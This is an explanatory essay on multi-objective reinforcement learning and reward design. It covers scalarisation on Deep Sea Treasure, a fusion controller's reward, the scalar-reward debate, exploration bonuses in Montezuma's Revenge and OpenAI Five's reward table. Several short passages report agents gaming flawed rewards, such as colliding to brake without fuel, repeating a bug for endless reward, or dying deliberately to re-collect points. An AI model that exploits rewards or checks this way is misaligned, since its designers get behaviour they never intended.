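Chebyshev scalarisation can select a middle treasure without a coin toss. The designer sets an ideal point that no trip can achieve, here 124 points of treasure in one step. The method measures how far each trip falls short of this ideal on treasure and on time, and multiplies each shortfall by a weight. The larger result is the trip's score, and the method selects the trip with the lowest score.

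Suppose each missing point of treasure has a weight of 1 and each extra step has a weight of 7. The treasure worth 50 is 74 points short of the largest treasure and takes 13 more steps than the nearest, which gives penalties of 74 and 91. Its score is the larger penalty, 91. The nearest treasure scores 123 because it is 123 points short, and the furthest scores 126 because it takes 18 extra steps. The treasures worth 24 and 74 score 100 and 112, so the treasure worth 50 has the lowest score and is chosen. A weighted sum with the same weights would send the submarine to the nearest treasure.

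Changing the weight on steps now moves the choice along the whole front. Weights of 2, 4, 7, 8, 10, 15, 18, 25, 50 and 100 select the ten treasures in order from the richest to the poorest. Roijers and colleagues cite other researchers' proof that the Chebyshev rule, with a small extra term to break ties, can make any policy on a Pareto front the best one.

A drawback of nonlinear scalarisation is that rewards no longer add up step by step. A submarine that has used ten steps should choose differently from one in the same cell that has used five, but ordinary Q-learning uses only the rewards still to come. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) handles this by giving the neural network the reward collected so far as an extra input. The designer also needs a suitable target point, which the paper describes as often hard to set in advance.

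### A smooth minimum in a fusion controller

A related rule rewards the agent mainly for whichever aim is going worst. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, used one to train a controller for a simulated tokamak, a ring-shaped device that holds hot plasma in magnetic fields. The controller had to raise the plasma's current and density and shape its boundary, while keeping the coils within their limits. Every millisecond, each error d became a component between 0 and 1,

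r = 1 / (1 + (d/g)²)

where g is the error at which the component is worth one half. The combined reward is an average in which low components count much more than high ones:

R = Σ wₖrₖ, with wₖ = exp(−5rₖ) / Σ exp(−5rⱼ)

If three components are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their plain average is 0.7, but R is 0.35. Raising the worst component to 0.4 lifts R to 0.47. Adishchev and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted the controller to satisfy all its aims to a similar degree, and a weighted sum lets it trade one aim for another.

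With this formula, raising one of the good components from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers the combined reward R slightly, from 0.354 to 0.347, because that component then counts for less in the average. Differentiating shows that a small improvement in component k changes R at a rate of wₖ(1 − 5(rₖ − R)), which is negative whenever the component is more than 0.2 above R. Roijers and colleagues treat it as a minimal requirement that improving on one aim, with no loss on the others, should never lower the total. This smooth minimum doesn't meet that requirement, although the loss in the example is small.

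The controller applied the rule at every step and then summed the results, so a standard learning algorithm could use it. This method rewards balance at every moment rather than over the whole run. It suits a plasma, which has to stay within limits all the time, but it would be useless for the submarine, which has no treasure until the last step.

The rule also left an exploration problem. The plasma has to detach from the wall partway through a run, but a controller that never tried this could still get a fairly high reward by holding the plasma where it was. Adishchev and colleagues therefore added 1 to the reward at every step after the transition. Because R never exceeds 1, the reward at any step after the transition is at least as high as the highest reward before it. The controller completed the transition in 86 percent of 1,024 test scenarios and kept the plasma detached to the end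 in 58 percent. Most failures came at the highest target currents, which the researchers think may be infeasible without extra heating. Around the transition, the controller stretched the plasma faster than its targets specified, which the researchers link to the large bonus for detaching.

### Limits and priorities

A designer who knows the acceptable limits can state them directly. For example, "bring back as much as possible in at most 14 steps" selects the treasure worth 50, and changing the limit can select any other treasure. Roijers and colleagues point out that a constraint is a strict priority, so every policy that meets it ranks above every policy that does not, regardless of how they perform on everything else.

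Lexicographic order ranks the aims and uses the second only to break ties on the first, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. In Deep Sea Treasure, putting treasure first selects the treasure worth 124, and putting speed first selects the one worth 1. Neither choice involves a tie, so the second aim has no effect and the treasures in between are never selected.

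Thresholds create the ties. In thresholded lexicographic order, the designer sets a level of treasure that is enough, say 40. The agent keeps separate estimates of the treasure and the steps still to come. At each move it does the following:

1. It treats every treasure estimate above 40 as 40.
2. It keeps the actions with the highest remaining estimate.
3. Among those, it takes the action that needs the fewest steps.

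The treasures worth 50, 74 and 124 now all count as 40, so the submarine goes to the nearest of them. With a threshold of 20, it would go to the treasure worth 24.

Dornheim (2022), in *gTLO*, trained one neural network that takes the threshold as an input, so the same network can fetch different treasures. After 250,000 training steps, it had found an average of 98 percent of the ten solutions. A comparable network trained on weighted sums found only the two extreme solutions in each of ten runs.

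Dornheim measured the results by hypervolume, the area of the graph that lies below and to the right of at least one solution, bounded at 25 steps. The ten treasures cover an area of 1,155, and the two extremes alone cover 762. The thresholded network averaged 1,154.6. The method requires any objective with a threshold to give reward only on the last step, a condition this map meets.

Dornheim also simulated deep drawing, in which a press forms a sheet of steel into a cup. The two aims were an even wall and low material use, and friction varied from one cup to the next. Weighted sums again produced solutions clustered near the two ends of the front, with a gap in the middle.

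### One trip or the average of many

With a nonlinear rule, the designer has to decide what to apply it to. Write u for the rule and G for the vector of total rewards from one trip. The two possibilities are

Rule applied to the average: u(E[G])

Average of the rule: E[u(G)]

A weighted sum gives the same score whether the designer applies it to the average trip or averages the scores of individual trips. The Chebyshev rule above, with weights of 1 and 7, gives different scores for the coin toss. The average trip brings back 62.5 in 10 steps. It falls 61.5 points short and takes 9 extra steps, which count as 63, so its score is 63. This is better than the 91 for the treasure worth 50. But the individual trips score 123 and 126, and their average of 124.5 is worse than 91. The coin toss is therefore better than the treasure worth 50 only if the designer applies the rule to the average trip.

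The 2022 benchmark survey illustrates the choice with medicine and traffic. A patient goes through a treatment once, so the outcome of that one run has to be good, and the doctor should score each possible outcome with the rule before averaging the scores. Traffic lights run the same policy repeatedly, so the survey treats the average result as what matters. A daily commuter might agree, but someone who needs an ambulance would not, because only that one trip matters to them.

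Randomness in the environment also makes learning harder. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* notes that extending Q-learning to reward vectors has significant shortcomings when rewards or movements are random. The submarine's map doesn't test for this because the result of every move is fixed.

### Learning a menu of policies

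Every rule so far needs weights, limits or a target before training. Another approach is to learn many policies and let someone choose among them later. Roijers and colleagues describe two situations in which this helps. In the first, a transport system may have to balance travel time against pollution credits whose price changes daily, and computing a new plan every day may take too long. In the second, nobody can state the weights at all, for instance when a new train line would spoil a beautiful view. People find it easier to choose among actual options than to weigh hypothetical trade-offs.

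The simplest way to build such a menu is to train one policy for each of many weights, but on the original map this produces many copies of the same two policies. Pareto Q-learning can learn the whole front in one run because it keeps, for every action, a set of reward vectors that no other vector beats on all aims. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) reports a neural network method that recovered all ten treasures, while one of the comparison methods found only the two at the ends of the front.

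Learning a set also gives the designer a way to encourage exploration. *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* feeds a random number into the network at the start of each trip, so that different numbers can produce different policies. It scores each trip by how close its result is to the best front so far, and adds a bonus if the result is unlike the others, to keep the policies from all gathering around one local optimum. Only trips that score better than average get the bonus, because rewarding every unusual result could also reinforce very bad ones.

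Finding more trade-offs cannot correct a reward component that measures the wrong thing. Cassimon and colleagues designed a harder version of Deep Sea Treasure in which the submarine accelerates and brakes, and a third reward component penalises fuel use. An action that causes a collision stops the submarine and uses no fuel. They point out that an agent could exploit this by running into things to brake without using fuel. A Pareto front computed from those three components would include this behaviour among its best trade-offs.

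### A comparison from November 2025

In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, Shah and Jeewa (2025) compared the weighted sum, the Chebyshev rule and Pareto Q-learning on the original treasures. For the two scalarisation rules, they trained a separate learner with each of 11 pairs of weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1. They trained for 400,000 steps with γ = 0.9 and averaged the results over ten repetitions.

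| | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | Pareto Q-learning | Full front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions found | 2 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Hypervolume | 777.66 | 779.28 | 801.82 | 801.84 |
| Distance from the full front | 4.12 | 3.61 | 0.14 | 0 |

The weighted sum found the nearest and furthest treasures, as the geometry predicts. With this discount factor, the best choice switches from the furthest treasure to the nearest at a step penalty of about 2.3 instead of 6.8. The furthest treasure therefore scores highest under seven of the 11 pairs of weights and the nearest under the other four, so nine of the runs could only repeat a solution that another run had found.

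The missing solutions barely reduce the hypervolume. Two of the ten solutions cover 97 percent of the area here, compared with 66 percent in Dornheim's experiment. Shah and Jeewa put the outer edge of the area at 50 steps, and discounting shrinks the furthest treasure from 124 to 18.6, so that treasure covers most of the area on its own. A researcher who looked only at the hypervolume might conclude that the weighted sum had nearly solved the problem.

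Pareto Q-learning did better than the table suggests, because the one solution it missed, the treasure worth 24, doesn't belong on the discounted front. After discounting, that treasure has a value of 6.78 and its 13 steps carry a time penalty of 7.46. The treasure worth 16 is better on both counts, with a discounted value of 6.89 and a time penalty of 6.13. The remaining nine solutions cover the full area, to within rounding.

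The Chebyshev result reflects a problem with learning more than with the rule. If the target is the best discounted return on each aim plus 4, the constant that Shah and Jeewa used, the 11 pairs of weights should select five different treasures: 1, 5, 16, 50 and 124. The learners ended with only the two extremes and one other, usually the treasure worth 3. Shah and Jeewa also saw both scalarised learners find solutions during training and then lose them, and suspected a bias towards certain regions. In the Chebyshev case, the rule itself probably contributed, because Q-learning relies on additive rewards and the rule does not provide them. In an earlier experiment that Dornheim cites, Q-learning with a Chebyshev rule also reached only 938 of the possible 1,155.

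In trial runs with less training, the agents often stopped at shallower treasures. An agent that returns with a middle treasure may therefore not have finished learning, even if its designer likes the compromise.

The ranking of the two rules reversed in a second test, Four-Room, a larger grid where the agent collects three kinds of shapes and the true front is unknown. The weighted sum reached a hypervolume of 71.4 and the Chebyshev rule reached 49. The paper's table lists 12 solutions for the weighted sum and 9 for the Chebyshev rule, although its text lists 14 and 11. Shah and Jeewa could not run Pareto Q-learning in Four-Room because its tables would have become too large. The experimental support for their advice to prefer methods that learn the whole front in one run therefore comes only from Deep Sea Treasure, a grid of 60 cells.

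### Can one number express every goal?

The submarine has become an example in a wider dispute. In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argued in *Reward is Enough* that maximising reward, by which they meant a single number, is sufficient to produce intelligence and its abilities. They described learning with several objectives as a solution to a special case. *Scalar reward is not enough* replies that the vector is the general case, because a single reward is a vector of length one. It adds that no weighted sum is maximised by a solution in a concave part of the front, and that a scalar cannot represent some preferences, such as lexicographic order.

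Deep Sea Treasure supports the point about weighted sums but not the broader claim that a scalar reward is inadequate. A designer who wants the treasure worth 50 can offer a reward of 1 for that treasure, nothing for the others, and a penalty of 0.01 per step. This reward is a single number, though not a weighted sum of the two original components, and the best policy under it is the 14-step trip. However, the designer must already know which treasure to reward.

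A designer without a map could give the negative Chebyshev score as the reward at the end of each trip. That reward depends on the number of steps taken, so the state has to include a step counter. With the original limit of 1,000 steps per trip, 60 states could become 60,000. Roijers and colleagues give such growth as a reason to use multi-objective methods even when the objectives can be converted to one number.

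Several theorems make the limits exact. David Abel and colleagues proved in 2021 that some tasks have no suitable reward if the reward may depend only on the current state and action. A small example shows why. A robot passes through two rooms and turns left or right in each. Its designer accepts any policy that turns different ways in the two rooms and rejects the others. Call the rewards L₁ and R₁ in the first room and L₂ and R₂ in the second. If both acceptable policies earn the highest return T, then

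L₁ + R₂ = T and R₁ + L₂ = T, so (L₁ + L₂) + (R₁ + R₂) = 2T

The two brackets are the returns of the rejected policies. They add up to 2T, so at least one is T or more, and the reward fails to separate good policies from bad. If the robot remembers its first turn and the reward may depend on that memory, a reward can separate them.

Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied three classes of task, including multi-objective problems. They derived conditions for when a step-by-step scalar reward can express a task, and found that it cannot express most tasks in any of the three classes. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Michael Bowling and colleagues, starts from the designer's preferences and gives five conditions under which such a reward exists. Four are standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth is about how preferences carry over from one time step to the next.

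Two of the axioms explain the difficult cases above. Under the independence axiom, if the treasure worth 50 is better than each of two other trips, it is also better than a coin toss between them. A designer who averages the outcomes of trips and then applies the Chebyshev rule prefers the coin toss, which violates the axiom, so no scalar reward can express that preference, even with a step counter. If the designer instead applies the rule to each trip and then averages the scores, the preference satisfies the axiom, and a scalar reward can express it once a step counter is added.

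Lexicographic order violates the continuity axiom, which rules out infinitely strong priorities. If treasure has absolute priority, any increase in the chance of a richer treasure justifies any number of extra steps, and no positive step penalty can reproduce that. The problem doesn't arise in Deep Sea Treasure, which is deterministic and has only ten treasures. Any step penalty below 0.5 ranks all ten exactly as a lexicographic order with treasure first would.

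Much of the apparent conflict comes from people answering different questions. The theorems are about which preferences a reward can express, while *Reward is Enough* is about which abilities an agent would develop while maximising some reward. An agent might well learn to see, remember and plan under a reward that doesn't exactly express anyone's preferences. Singh and Precup worked on both that paper and the 2021 theorem. *Scalar reward is not enough* accepts that an agent could acquire knowledge or learn to imitate from a scalar reward.

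Sutton's reward hypothesis conflicts with the theorems if "all goals" includes preferences that violate the axioms. A defender can reply that such preferences are irrational, or that the state should include more memory. Adding memory works for the two rooms but not for the coin toss. The theorems don't settle whether it is irrational to care about averages as the Chebyshev designer does, because that is a question about values.

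The two sides also disagree about what to build. Silver and colleagues expect a general method for one reward to cover the special cases, while *Scalar reward is not enough* argues that a powerful agent with a single fixed reward would be more likely to behave unsafely. Deep Sea Treasure shows on a small scale why a vector reward makes it easier to adapt to new priorities. A user can send Dornheim's network to a different treasure by changing one input, whereas a learner trained only on the sum has to start learning again.

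## Montezuma's Revenge: adding a bonus for exploration to the score

A submarine that steers at random in Deep Sea Treasure soon reaches some treasure, though it may be worth only 1. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game for the Atari 2600 console, random play earns points only about once in half a million steps. Researchers therefore began to reward agents for reaching unfamiliar situations as well as for scoring. This made the reward a weighted sum of score and novelty, although the designers wanted novelty only because it might lead to points.

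### Why early agents learned so little from the score

The player moves through rooms full of traps and collects keys to open doors. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, list the steps to the first key: go down a ladder, go down a rope, go down another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The chance of getting the key is the chance of completing each step, multiplied together. If random play got through each step one time in ten, it would reach the key once in 100,000 attempts. All the other attempts score zero, so an agent that dies just below the key gets the same reward as one that falls off the first ladder.

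Each extra stage multiplies the difficulty, as each extra junction did for the delivery robot. Salimans and Chen found that training time on a toy path much like that robot's route grew exponentially with its length.

*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) reported that most published agents scored close to zero on average and never saw most of the first level's 24 rooms. More computing power helped a little, and by 2018 several agents with no special exploration method reliably scored about 2,500 (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, 2018). But to finish the level, an agent has to visit at least 15 rooms, collect three of the four keys and save two of them until the third-to-last room (*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, 2026).

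### Paying for novelty

The bonus method trains the agent on

reward = game score + β × novelty

where β is the weight of the bonus. The simplest measure of novelty counts visits. If the agent has been in a state N times, its novelty is 1/√N, so with β = 0.05 the bonus is 0.05 when N is 1, 0.025 when N is 4 and 0.005 when N is 100. Statistical uncertainty about a state shrinks at the same rate.

Plain counts don't work on a video game, because the exact same screen rarely appears twice and almost every count would be zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced them with pseudo-counts. Their program keeps a model of how likely each screen is. It notes the probability ρ of the current screen, updates the model with that screen, and notes the new probability ρ′. One more sighting raises the probability a lot for a strange screen, relative to where it started, and hardly at all for a familiar one.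 The pseudo-count is

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

For a screen that appeared twice in 100 steps, a model that only counts would give ρ = 2/100 and ρ′ = 3/101, and the formula returns 2. With a model that generalises, seeing one screen also partly raises the counts of similar screens. With this bonus, the agent learned to pass through 15 rooms consistently within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points.

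Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, measures novelty by prediction error instead:

1. The designer creates a neural network with random settings, which turns each screen into a list of numbers, and never changes it.
2. A second network learns to predict that list from the screens the agent sees.
3. The agent's bonus is the squared difference between the two lists.

The second network predicts these arbitrary lists well for screens like those it has trained on and badly for others, so the bonus is high in a new room and fades as the room becomes familiar.

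Burda and colleagues compared this method with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, trained on the score alone. Agents averaged 8,152 points with the bonus and 2,497 without it, compared with 4,753 for an average human player. One longer run visited all 24 rooms and passed the first level once. Even agents that never received the score found more than half the rooms, because seeking new rooms led them to collect the keys needed to enter them. But in Pitfall!, another Atari game with very rare rewards, agents found no positive reward with or without the bonus.

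### The bonus weight as a rate of exchange

With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 per step that never fades is worth

0.01 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1

or one point received immediately. A key that adds 1 to the reward on the hundredth step is worth only 0.37 now, so a permanent bonus of 0.0037 per step is worth as much as the key. A designer who thinks of 0.01 as a tiny nudge may have outbid the game.

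An exploration bonus that fades does less damage than one that doesn't. After 10,000 visits to a state, the count bonus with β = 0.05 has fallen to 0.0005 per step, and staying there forever adds at most 0.05 in discounted bonus. But unlike potential-based shaping, the bonus does not cancel out over a trajectory, so it can change which policy is best while it lasts.

The stated weights can also differ from how much the score and the bonus actually count. Bellemare and colleagues added 0.01 to the pseudo-count before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. A new screen therefore earns 0.5, ten times the bonus at a pseudo-count of 1. Burda and colleagues gave the score a weight of 2 and the bonus a weight of 1, but first divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much its returns vary. They also capped every change in score at 1 point, so a large prize counted the same as a small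 one.

The score and the bonus also had different discount factors. A point 500 steps away counts as 0.61 at γ = 0.999 but only 0.007 at γ = 0.99, and rewards in this game can be hundreds of steps apart. Raising γ to 0.999 for the score greatly improved results, but raising it for the bonus too made them worse. Future bonuses were counted past the end of a game, since an agent that loses all future novelty when it dies may avoid risky jumps. Future score was counted only until the game ended, because otherwise an agent could have collected an early reward, died on purpose and started again, much like the bicycle agent that rode in circles.

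On the first level, there are four keys for six doors, and any key opens any door but disappears once used. Opening a door earns points immediately, but the last room is behind two doors, so to reach it the agent has to save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut. The weighted bonus for saving keys would have to exceed the points lost by not using them. Burda and colleagues found that the bonus was too small, and their agent rarely found this strategy. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped between laser gates. The researchers suspect that these dangerous moments stayed somewhat novel because the agent had rarely experienced them.

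No single weight on the exploration bonus suits every game. Chen, Hong and colleagues tested several weights on a selection of Atari games in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (2022). Making the bonus about as large as the score greatly improved results in James Bond but worsened them in Yars' Revenge.

### The random television

If the bonus is the agent's error in predicting what it will see next, a television that shows random pictures is a permanent source of reward, because the agent can never learn to predict the next picture. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 1991, soon after he proposed prediction error as a reward.

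In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to cross a maze of nine rooms to a goal worth 1 point. Trained on the goal alone, the agent never reached it, but with a bonus for prediction error it usually learned to reach the goal every time. When they added a television to the maze and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents still reached the goal consistently after much longer training.

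The noisy-TV problem, in which an agent rewarded for prediction errors keeps returning to a source of randomness, also occurs in Montezuma's Revenge. To stop agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, researchers often make the game repeat the previous action with a probability of 25 percent. An agent at the edge of a room then can't predict whether its next step will take it into the neighbouring room. When Burda and colleagues rewarded errors in predicting the next screen, the agent kept moving back and forth between two rooms and scored 400 points.

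Random network distillation avoids this trap because the second network predicts a fixed function of the current screen, which involves no chance. An agent using it can still be distracted, though. Chen and colleagues put dots at random places along a corridor at the start of each episode, and the changing arrangements kept producing a bonus. The agent explored the corridor and did worse at finding the real goal than an agent with no bonus.

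Another answer is to reward learning progress, the fall in prediction error, rather than the error itself. A random picture produces large errors that never fall, so the agent soon gets no bonus for looking at it. In 2018, Burda and colleagues considered such methods too computationally demanding to run at scale. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports a version that made progress in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

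Better measures of novelty can't help when a bug lets the agent collect rewards forever. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026) describes such a bug in one room of each level. If the agent jumps off a rope and hits a platform while carrying a key, it loses the key and collects a reward. The key in the first room eventually reappears, so the agent can repeat this without leaving the level. The researchers wrote a detector for the jump and discarded any run in which the agent made it.

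### Go-Explore: remembering where novelty was left

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, identified a failure they call detachment, which occurs because the bonus fades. An agent that starts between two mazes might explore half of the west maze, then wander by chance into the east maze and explore all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze still offers plenty of novelty, but the path to it no longer does, and the network may no longer be able to follow it. A related problem, derailment, arises because agents explore by adding random actions even while returning to a promising place. If 5 percent of actions go wrong, an agent completes a route of 100 exact actions about 0.6 percent of the time.

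Go-Explore keeps an archive of places and how to reach them. It repeats four steps:

1. Pick a place from the archive, favouring those that seem promising, for example because the agent has rarely visited them.
2. Return there without any random exploration, most simply by loading a saved state of the game.
3. Explore from there with random actions.
4. Add any new places to the archive, and replace an old route if the new one scores higher or is shorter.

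Go-Explore treats a group of similar screens as one place. Its first version shrank each screen to 11 by 8 grey pixels with a few levels of brightness, and screens that then looked identical counted as the same place. Novelty affects where exploration starts and the score helps decide which route to keep, so the two never have to be added together. Designers still use weights when they pick places using knowledge of the game. In the settings that *TopoExplore* (2026) lists for Montezuma's Revenge, a place's weight is divided by ten for each level it lies below the highest level reached.

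The saved routes are fixed sequences of actions that would fail if the game varied at all. A second phase therefore trains a network to play reliably, using a modified version of a method by Salimans and Chen. The agent starts just before the end of a recorded run, learns to finish from there, and then starts a little earlier each time. For a sequence of N exact actions, training time grows with N² instead of exponentially. Salimans and Chen used one human recording with a score of 71,500, and their agent beat that score by picking up more diamonds.

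Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, reported the scores of an improved version, shown here with the earlier results:

| Player or method | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, score only | 2,497 | Average, with random repeats of actions |
| Average human | 4,753 | |
| Pseudo-counts | 6,600 | One run |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | Average, with random repeats |
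| One human recording | 74,500 | Little randomness; about 10,000 with random repeats |
| Go-Explore, shrunken screens | 43,791 | Average, with random repeats |
| Go-Explore, game knowledge | 1,731,645 | Average, with random repeats |
| Human world record | 1.2 million | |

The game knowledge consisted of the agent's position, room, level and keys, and it raised the score about fortyfold. Go-Explore also depends on loading saved states, which a physical robot can't do, although Ecoffet and colleagues describe a variant in which a trained policy returns to those states instead. They tested the main method on a simulated robot arm that received a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. PPO found no reward in a billion frames, and neither did an agent with a count bonus based on Go-Explore's description of places. Go-Explore found routes to all four shelves, and the trained policies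 succeeded in 99 percent of trials.

Agents passed the human record on Montezuma's Revenge years ago. Researchers still use the game to compare exploration methods, and *TopoExplore* runs both Go-Explore and random network distillation as baselines, but longer games have replaced it as a measure of what AI can do. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four agents based on a Google model the single goal of defeating Minecraft's final dragon. The agents planned the work, wrote their own programs, and succeeded after 27 hours and 605 deaths.

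### Keeping the two aims apart

Adding the bonus to the score combines two quantities that the designer may later want to separate. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, point out that old bonuses remain in the agent's value estimates after the novelty has gone, which can keep the agent moving between neighbouring states. Changing the bonus's weight halfway through training affects only future rewards.

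They treat exploration as an objective of its own, as multi-objective methods do. The agent learns Q(s, a), the expected return from the task, and U(s, a), the expected return from the bonus, and picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + κU(s, a)

Suppose going left has Q = 0.5 and U = 0.1, and going right has Q = 0.2 and U = 1. With κ = 0.5, the totals Q + κU are 0.55 and 0.7, so the agent goes right. If the designer sets κ to zero, the agent goes left without any retraining. An agent that had learned only the totals could not make this switch. The designer still has to choose κ, but can raise it when the agent seems stuck and drop it once the exploration budget runs out.

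Chen and colleagues instead limit what the bonus may cost. Their method maximises score plus bonus, on condition that the resulting policy earns as high a score as the best policy trained on the score alone. Nobody knows that best score in advance, so the method trains two policies side by side, one on the score and one on

(1 + α) × score + bonus

The value of α rises when the second policy scores less than the first and falls when it scores more. A higher α makes the score count for more relative to the bonus. In the corridor with the dots, α fell while the agent was searching for the goal and rose after the agent found it.

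On 61 Atari games, an agent with the ordinary bonus had a 49 percent chance of outscoring an agent without one, so on average the bonus made no difference. With the constraint, the chance rose to 65 percent. Most of the benefit probably comes from games where the bonus had been a distraction. On games where the bonus already helped, the constrained version's average was slightly higher, but well within the margin of error. The gains were less consistent with a different kind of bonus. The protection is also approximate, because the score-only policy may be poor. If that policy has never scored a point, the constraint rules out nothing, which is harmless in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge because the agent has no score to lose there.

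### Why one reward tends to produce one way of acting

Exploration bonuses make an agent's behaviour more varied during training, but the trained agent usually settles on one strategy. When a policy randomises between actions, its expected reward is an average over those actions, so it can't exceed the expected reward of the best of them. Some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is therefore at least as good as any policy that randomises.

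Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who both later worked on Go-Explore, introduced novelty search in 2008. To get variety, it ignores the objective and scores each result by its distance from the most similar earlier results. Burda and colleagues did something similar in their curiosity study, rewarding agents only for prediction error and not for the game score. The agents still outscored random play in at least 70 percent of the Atari games. The researchers suggest that this is because game designers arrange levels so that a curious player makes progress. In some games, though, the curious agents did worse than random play.

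GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, published in June, keep the objective but assume that the designer is unsure what it is. They replace the single reward function with several possible ones, each with a probability. The agent draws n actions independently from its policy π, and each reward function R counts only the best of them:

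J(π) = E[ maxᵢ R(Yᵢ) ]

where Y₁ to Yₙ are the actions and the average runs over both the actions and the reward functions.

Suppose a program recommends films to someone who likes either only comedies or only thrillers, with equal probability. It makes two suggestions, each a comedy with probability p, and earns 1 if at least one of them suits. A comedy fan is satisfied with probability 1 − (1 − p)² and a thriller fan with probability 1 − p², so

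J = ½[1 − (1 − p)²] + ½[1 − p²] = ½ + p(1 − p)

Always suggesting comedies gives 0.5, and an even split gives 0.75, the highest possible value. With a single suggestion, every p gives 0.5, so an ordinary reward provides no reason to vary the suggestions. GX-Chen and colleagues proved that the even split is the only optimum for any number of equally likely reward functions, each satisfied by a different action, when n is at least 2. A film that suits nobody gets a probability of zero, whereas an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness for its own sake, would give it some probability.

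When one taste is likelier than the other, the best policy favours it. If 80 percent of users like comedies, the formula in the paper gives p = 0.8 for two suggestions and 0.67 for three. The designer can therefore set the mixture, which was not possible with the step penalty in Deep Sea Treasure. But variety now reduces satisfaction among users who see only one suggestion. The 80/20 mixture satisfies 68 percent of them, while always suggesting comedies would satisfy 80 percent.

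GX-Chen and colleagues tested the objective on language models solving mathematics problems. In one experiment, four reward functions each required a correct answer within a different range of lengths. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, whereas the new objective produced answers in all four ranges with no loss of accuracy. In another experiment, eight judges each rewarded the answer they took to be correct, but only six, three or one of them were right. The model had no information about which judges were right. The new objective did better than ordinary training and two cautious rules, one that used the lowest of the eight rewards and one that subtracted a penalty when the judges disagreed.

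## Dota 2 and StarCraft II: hand-set weights and narrow strategies

In Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, a match lasts about 45 minutes and only the final result counts. Rewards are similarly rare in Montezuma's Revenge, where researchers added a bonus for novelty. OpenAI's researchers instead rewarded twenty things besides the win, such as gold and destroyed towers, and chose the weights themselves. Their system, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions in April 2019. In the same year, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top league of the war game StarCraft II. Its main reward was the match result, and recordings of human games provided much of the guidance that OpenAI had supplied through weighted rewards.

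### The reward table

In Dota 2, each player controls a character called a hero. Two teams defend bases in opposite corners of the map, and a team wins by destroying the other's main building. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march continually along three paths, or lanes, between the bases. Heroes grow much stronger during a match by collecting gold and experience, mainly from killing creeps and enemy heroes.

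Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, published the whole reward table. These are its main entries:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the match | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Every hero on the team |
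| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |
| Striking the last blow on a creep | −0.16 | That hero |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | That hero |
| Gaining one point of experience | 0.002 | That hero |
| Going from no health to full health | 2 | That hero |
| Spending one second in the wrong lane | −0.15 | That hero |

The table gives killing an enemy hero a weight of −0.6, but a kill also brings gold and experience, which have their own positive weights. If a kill brings 300 gold and 200 experience (invented numbers), those are worth 1.8 and 0.4, and the −0.6 reduces the total from 2.2 to 1.6. The entry for the last blow on a creep works the same way and leaves a total of about 0.4. Because the components overlap, the total reward for a kill depends on several rows. Raising the weight on gold from 0.006 to 0.008, for example, would also raise the reward for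 this kill from 1.6 to 2.2.

The value of health depends on how much the hero has left. A hero with a fraction x of its full health has

(x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

units of health value, and each unit is worth 2. Losing the first half of its health therefore costs the hero 0.56, and losing the second half costs 1.44. This builds in the assumption that a wound matters more when the hero is already weak. Berner and colleagues set the curve once and never tuned it.

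The team wrote the rest of the table in much the same way, at the start of the project and from its own knowledge of the game. It made minor changes when new versions came out, and judged that its first choice had worked fairly well. According to OpenAI (2018), most of the entries are things that human players track to see how they are doing. The table was loosely modelled on potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee. For example, a hero keeps the reward for gold even after spending or losing the gold.

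Agents can play well even when their reward function contains a mistake. OpenAI had already trained a Dota 2 team that beat amateurs when it found a bug in the training code that gave agents a large negative reward for reaching level 25, which players normally want to reach.

### Adjusting for opponents, time and teammates

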